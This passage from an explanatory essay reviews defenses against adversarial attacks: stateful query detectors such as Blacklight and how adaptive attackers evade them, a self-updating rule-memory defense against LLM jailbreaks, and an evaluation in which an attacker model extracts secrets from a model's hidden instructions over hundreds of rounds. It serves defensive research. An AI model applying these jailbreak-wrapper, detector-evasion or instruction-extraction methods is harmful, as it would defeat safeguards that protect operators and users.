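Dent updates its parameters without using random numbers and starts from the same parameters each time, so a batch that fools it once should fool it every time the attacker sends it. An image's classification can depend on the other images in its batch, but an attacker who fills the whole batch controls those too. Chen and colleagues came closest to testing this when they let the attacker collect many images and choose the order in which Dent received them. They report that this broke Dent completely.

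Dent would be closer to what Goodfellow wanted if it kept its updates, but Wang and colleagues warn that dynamic defenses could drift, which would make them hard to certify. Goodfellow had similarly explained that models are usually frozen because engineers can test a frozen model thoroughly before release, but can't verify in advance that a training process will keep producing reliable updates.

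Benchmarks did little to encourage work on the problem. RobustBench, a public ranking of defenses, did not accept models that optimize anything while classifying, so Dent was ineligible. The reason for the rule is sensible, since tests with standard attacks can make such defenses look much stronger than they are, as happened with Dent.

Croce and colleagues found the same problem in nine other adaptive defenses. Seven try to clean up the image before classifying it, and the other two adjust the network's internal computations. Using attacks suited to each defense, Croce and colleagues measured lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all nine. One fell from a reported 51 percent to under 4, and another from 70 to 34. Four made an already robust model slightly worse.

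Some of the others improved on a weak starting model. The defense that scored 34 percent used a network that scored zero without it, but good fixed models already scored much higher in 2022. Croce and colleagues concluded that none of the nine significantly improved on fixed defenses, while classification took 2 to 518 times as long. They still considered the approach promising. These defenses mostly seem to adapt to an input and then start afresh, so an attacker could repeat an error against them much as against a fixed model. That makes them a poor test of Goodfellow's idea.

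Adding abstention did not make adaptation work either in the one case that Chen and colleagues tried. They tested Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm on a neural network for road signs. It handled images from one standard attack as intended. But it accepted images from another attack, which caused many errors, and it rejected all of a set of harmless images with changes such as slightly higher brightness. These results don't contradict the algorithm's original guarantee, which assumes a much simpler class of classifiers.

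### Retraining with secret random numbers

Chen and colleagues found one defense that held up better than a fixed model. The defender waits for a batch of inputs and then trains a new model adversarially, using random numbers drawn after the attacker has committed to the batch. The attacker knows the training method but can't know exactly which model it will produce.

To test this, they trained ten models with different random numbers and altered images to fool all ten at once. They then trained another model from scratch and checked whether the images fooled it too. On CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy was 54.12 percent against the strongest attack they tried, compared with 45.29 percent for a fixed model that the attacker knew in full. On digits, robust accuracy rose from 86.61 to 94.27 percent. Accuracy on ordinary images did not fall.

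The benefit appears to come from secrecy rather than from anything the model learns from the attacker's inputs, which makes the defense more like fMTD than Dent. The CIFAR-10 results give a rough measure of the kind of fading Goodfellow hoped for. An attacker who knew everything about the model except its random numbers did about nine points worse than one who had the model itself. Song and colleagues' much better results are probably due in large part to their weaker attacker, who used a single network and faint alterations. Models that differed in more than their random numbers might gain more than nine points, but the defender would have to keep those differences secret as well.

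Nine points is a substantial improvement by the standards of this field, but training a model from scratch for every batch takes a lot of computation for that gain. It also does less against correlated attacks than one would expect from a nine-point improvement. About 46 percent of the altered images still fooled a model that the attacker had never seen, close to the 50 percent that Goodfellow calculated for the best possible fixed randomized model. An attacker who can choose what to send would keep only the images that fooled all ten practice models, and those would probably fool the next one more than 46 percent of the time.

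## Does remembering earlier queries work better?

Most defenses that swap or update models lack the other parts of Goodfellow's "AND", namely abstention, human labels for suspicious inputs and limits on queries, so they may be a poor test of his idea. Query limits, at least, would barely affect most honest users, who don't need many queries.

Goodfellow also suggested extending the memorization defense to refuse approximate matches as well as exact ones. Other researchers have since built something very similar, called stateful detection, for a different purpose.

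### Detecting the search for an adversarial example

In many black-box attacks, the attacker sends thousands of slightly different versions of an image and uses each answer to choose the next version. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) built a detector for this pattern in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*. (Steven Chen is not the Chen whose group tested Dent and RMC.) Their paper doesn't cite Goodfellow's, although Carlini had worked with him on the bird-or-bicycle contest.

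A small neural network, the encoder, first turns each query into a list of 256 numbers. Chen and colleagues trained it to give similar lists to an image and a shifted, rotated or brightened copy, and dissimilar lists to different images. Comparing raw pixels would be simpler, but a slight rotation can change most of them, and the service would have to store its users' pictures. For each new query $x$, the detector finds the $k$ most similar earlier queries from the same account and averages their distances from $x$:

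$$D(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\|E(x)-E(x_i)\|$$

Here $E$ is the encoder, $x_1,\dots,x_k$ are the earlier queries, and $k$ is 50. If $D(x)$ falls below a threshold, the service cancels the account and clears its history. At this threshold, 0.1 percent of images trigger a false alarm when a user sends the whole CIFAR-10 training set in random order.

An attacker needs a new account after each detection, so Chen and colleagues measured the effort an attack takes by counting its detections. Two standard attacks always succeeded eventually, but one needed 288 accounts on average and the other 6,377. Both figures work out to one detection every 51 queries. The detector can't catch attacks more often than that because it needs 50 earlier queries for comparison.

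Chen and colleagues also tested attackers who disguise their queries to look less alike. Attackers who made simple changes to the picture, such as adjusting its brightness, succeeded at most 55 percent of the time and still needed more than 100 accounts per success. An attacker who trained a network to disguise the queries succeeded 76 percent of the time and needed 97 accounts per success. The same attack would have needed only 12 if the detector had compared raw pixels. Whether 97 accounts is a lot depends on the service. It probably is if each one requires a valid credit card, but it wouldn't be a problem for the forger on Goodfellow's anonymous upload site.

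The detector doesn't help against transferred images, because the attacker searches on another model and sends only the finished image. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest also training the classifier on adversarial examples from several other networks. In their test, transferred images from two standard attacks fooled an ordinary classifier 59 and 74 percent of the time, but fooled a classifier with this training only 16 and 14 percent of the time. However, the training raised the error rate on ordinary images from 7.8 to 14.6 percent, so a test set attacker would need about 7 tries to find an error instead of 13. The "AND" comparison doesn't account for the possibility that one part of a defense can weaken another.

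### Refusing queries instead of closing accounts

In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) assumed that attackers can open as many accounts as they like. Their system compares each query with queries from all users and refuses suspicious queries instead of canceling accounts.

Blacklight compares images using hashes instead of a neural network. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, which removes very small alterations, and divides the image into thousands of short overlapping strips. A hash function then converts each strip into a number that is practically impossible to reverse. The top 50 numbers are the image's fingerprint, and Blacklight refuses any image that shares more than 25 of them with an earlier query. The hash also depends on a secret random value, so even attackers who know the design can't compute the fingerprints.

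Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on each of four image datasets. It detected all of them, usually within seven queries, although detecting one slow attack took up to 48 on average. When Blacklight refused the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, attackers who continued with new accounts beat Chen and colleagues' detector 78 to 100 percent of the time. That detector can flag at most one query in 51, or just under 2 percent. Blacklight flagged 69 percent of the queries in the slow attack and over 96 percent in the others.

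This comparison gives Goodfellow's "AND" some support. Both systems remember queries and detect the attacks, but only the one that refuses most of the attacker's queries stops an attacker with many accounts. Blacklight can't detect transferred attacks either, and Li and colleagues recommend the same extra training as Chen's group.

### Would these systems stop a repeated error?

In the test set attack, the attacker sends unrelated photographs instead of building an adversarial example, and so looks like any other user until one causes an error. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their defense can't prevent that first error, which they calculate would take about 13 images to find with their classifier. The attacker could be detected only after starting to repeat the image that caused it.

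Neither group tested repetition, but Blacklight's design suggests that it would refuse the first repeat, because identical images have identical fingerprints. It is in effect a memorization defense with approximate matching, at least until it clears its stored fingerprints, which Li and colleagues suggest doing every day or two. Chen and colleagues' detector can't react until it has 50 earlier queries, so a known error could work about 50 times on a new account.

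Like the memorization defense, Blacklight would also refuse some honest users, such as the second person to upload a popular picture. Li and colleagues report false alarms on fewer than 0.1 percent of images, but they tested only on benchmarks, where this problem doesn't show up.

Approximate matching creates a further difficulty, since a detector that catches more disguised queries will also refuse more honest ones. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proved a limit of this kind. Suppose that the attacker adds random noise $\delta$ to an image. Let $M$ be the average distance between two ordinary images, and suppose the encoder stretches distances by a factor of between $K_L$ and $K_U$. If the detector mistakes two ordinary images for a match with probability $\alpha_{\text{fp}}$, its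 chance of catching the noisy copy is at most

$$\alpha_{\text{det}} \le \Pr\left[\|\delta\| \le \frac{K_U}{K_L}\cdot\frac{M}{1-\alpha_{\text{fp}}}\right]$$

The limit rises with the false alarm rate and falls as the noise grows. But the right-hand side of the bracketed inequality is always at least $M$, so the theorem is weak unless the noise is about as large as the difference between two unrelated pictures.

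The experiments by Hooda and colleagues are more useful. They tested Blacklight and a similar system on large samples from two image collections. Catching more of the noisy queries always meant more false alarms, and larger noise made the tradeoff worse. Larger noise also gave the attacker poorer information about how to alter the image. That helps against an attacker who is still searching for an error, but an attacker who has already found one needs only a disguised copy that still fools the model.

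Attacks have also improved. In *AdvQDet*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) retested three systems, including Blacklight and Chen and colleagues' detector, against attacks that adapt to the detector. The attacks' average success rates were 86 to 87 percent. Their own system, AdvQDet, reduced the success rate of the same attacks to zero, but Blacklight had also done this against the attacks its designers first tried.

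When AdvQDet finds a match, it returns the stored answer to the earlier query. A searching attacker learns nothing new from this, and an honest user who sends a popular picture still gets an answer. But if the stored answer is wrong, every repeat of the query gets the same wrong answer. A system can therefore remember every query and still be a "sitting duck" for the test set attack. Refusing to answer matching queries, which AdvQDet's designers mention as an alternative, would avoid this.

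### Language models that learn from attacks

Language models are similarly vulnerable to repeated attacks. A "jailbreak" is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse, often by wrapping the request in something else, such as a role-play. Once attackers find a wrapper that works, they can reuse it for other requests.

*A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, August 2026) describes a system that writes a new rule after each jailbreak it detects. The model's weights stay frozen, but the growing memory of rules changes its answers, so the system is dynamic in Goodfellow's sense.

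The language model first labels the type of wrapper in a prompt, if there is one. The system then looks up at most two relevant rules, decides whether to refuse, answer cautiously or answer normally, and writes a response. Afterward the same model grades the response for harmfulness from 1 to 10. If the grade is 7 or higher, the system stores a rule that describes the wrapper but not the harmful topic, so the rule also covers other requests in the same wrapper.

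Hu and Hooi tested 520 harmful requests, using four types of wrapper and three models. Without a defense, between 5 and 58 percent of attacks succeeded, depending on the model and the wrapper. With the rule memory, between 0.1 and 3.5 percent succeeded, even counting early attacks that arrived before there were any rules. On Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the success rate fell to almost zero after the first 20 prompts. Accuracy on two ordinary benchmarks dropped by at most 2.3 points, but the system needed about three times as many model calls.

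When Hu and Hooi stopped the memory from updating, the same kind of attack kept succeeding. This is more direct evidence than any from the image defenses that changing during use can help. Removing the step that selects relevant rules, or the one that enforces them, also made attacks much more successful, as the "AND" implies. However, the main test favored the system, because prompts with the same type of wrapper arrived one after another and a single rule could cover many of them. Hu and Hooi report that the defense also held up against an attack that combined wrappers.

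The system will treat a repeated jailbreak differently only if it detected the first success. This is a weakness because the model that grades the response is the same one the jailbreak has just worked on. The system also never writes a rule about a prompt that it has labeled harmless. The memorization defense doesn't depend on such judgments, because it refuses every repeat whether or not the first answer was right. But Hu and Hooi's rules can cover prompts that share only a wrapper, which a search for near-duplicates would probably miss. The automatic grader also does some of the labeling that Goodfellow wanted humans to do, more cheaply but probably less reliably.

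Deep, Emmons and colleagues (April 2026) used a more persistent attacker in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. ("Prompt injection" means using input to override the instructions of whoever runs the system.) They gave a model hidden instructions containing three secrets and had another model try to extract them. The attacker sent ten prompts per round for up to 500 rounds and learned from the responses. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems.

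Of the nine configurations tested, only the two with an output filter leaked nothing. The filter is ordinary code outside the model that blocks any response containing text from the hidden instructions. Five other defenses, which gave the model extra instructions or screened its input, lasted 39 to 277 rounds before a nearly complete leak. A combination of all the defenses except the filter leaked only fragments, in about 0.5 percent of attacks.

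None of the nine configurations learns from past attacks, so a prompt that worked once would be just as likely to work again. The filter's success doesn't contradict Goodfellow, because his argument exempts a fixed model that makes no errors. Checking a response for known text is a task a program can do perfectly, unlike recognizing what is in a photograph. The test was also easy for the filter, since Deep and colleagues counted leaks by looking for much the same text that it blocks. They acknowledge that both the filter and their scoring would miss a leak that was worded differently.

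Their results also support Goodfellow's proposal to limit access. After 25 rounds, or 250 attempts, none of the defenses had leaked everything, although most of those without a filter had started to leak. A limit of 250 attempts would have prevented the worst leaks, unless the attacker got around it by opening another account.
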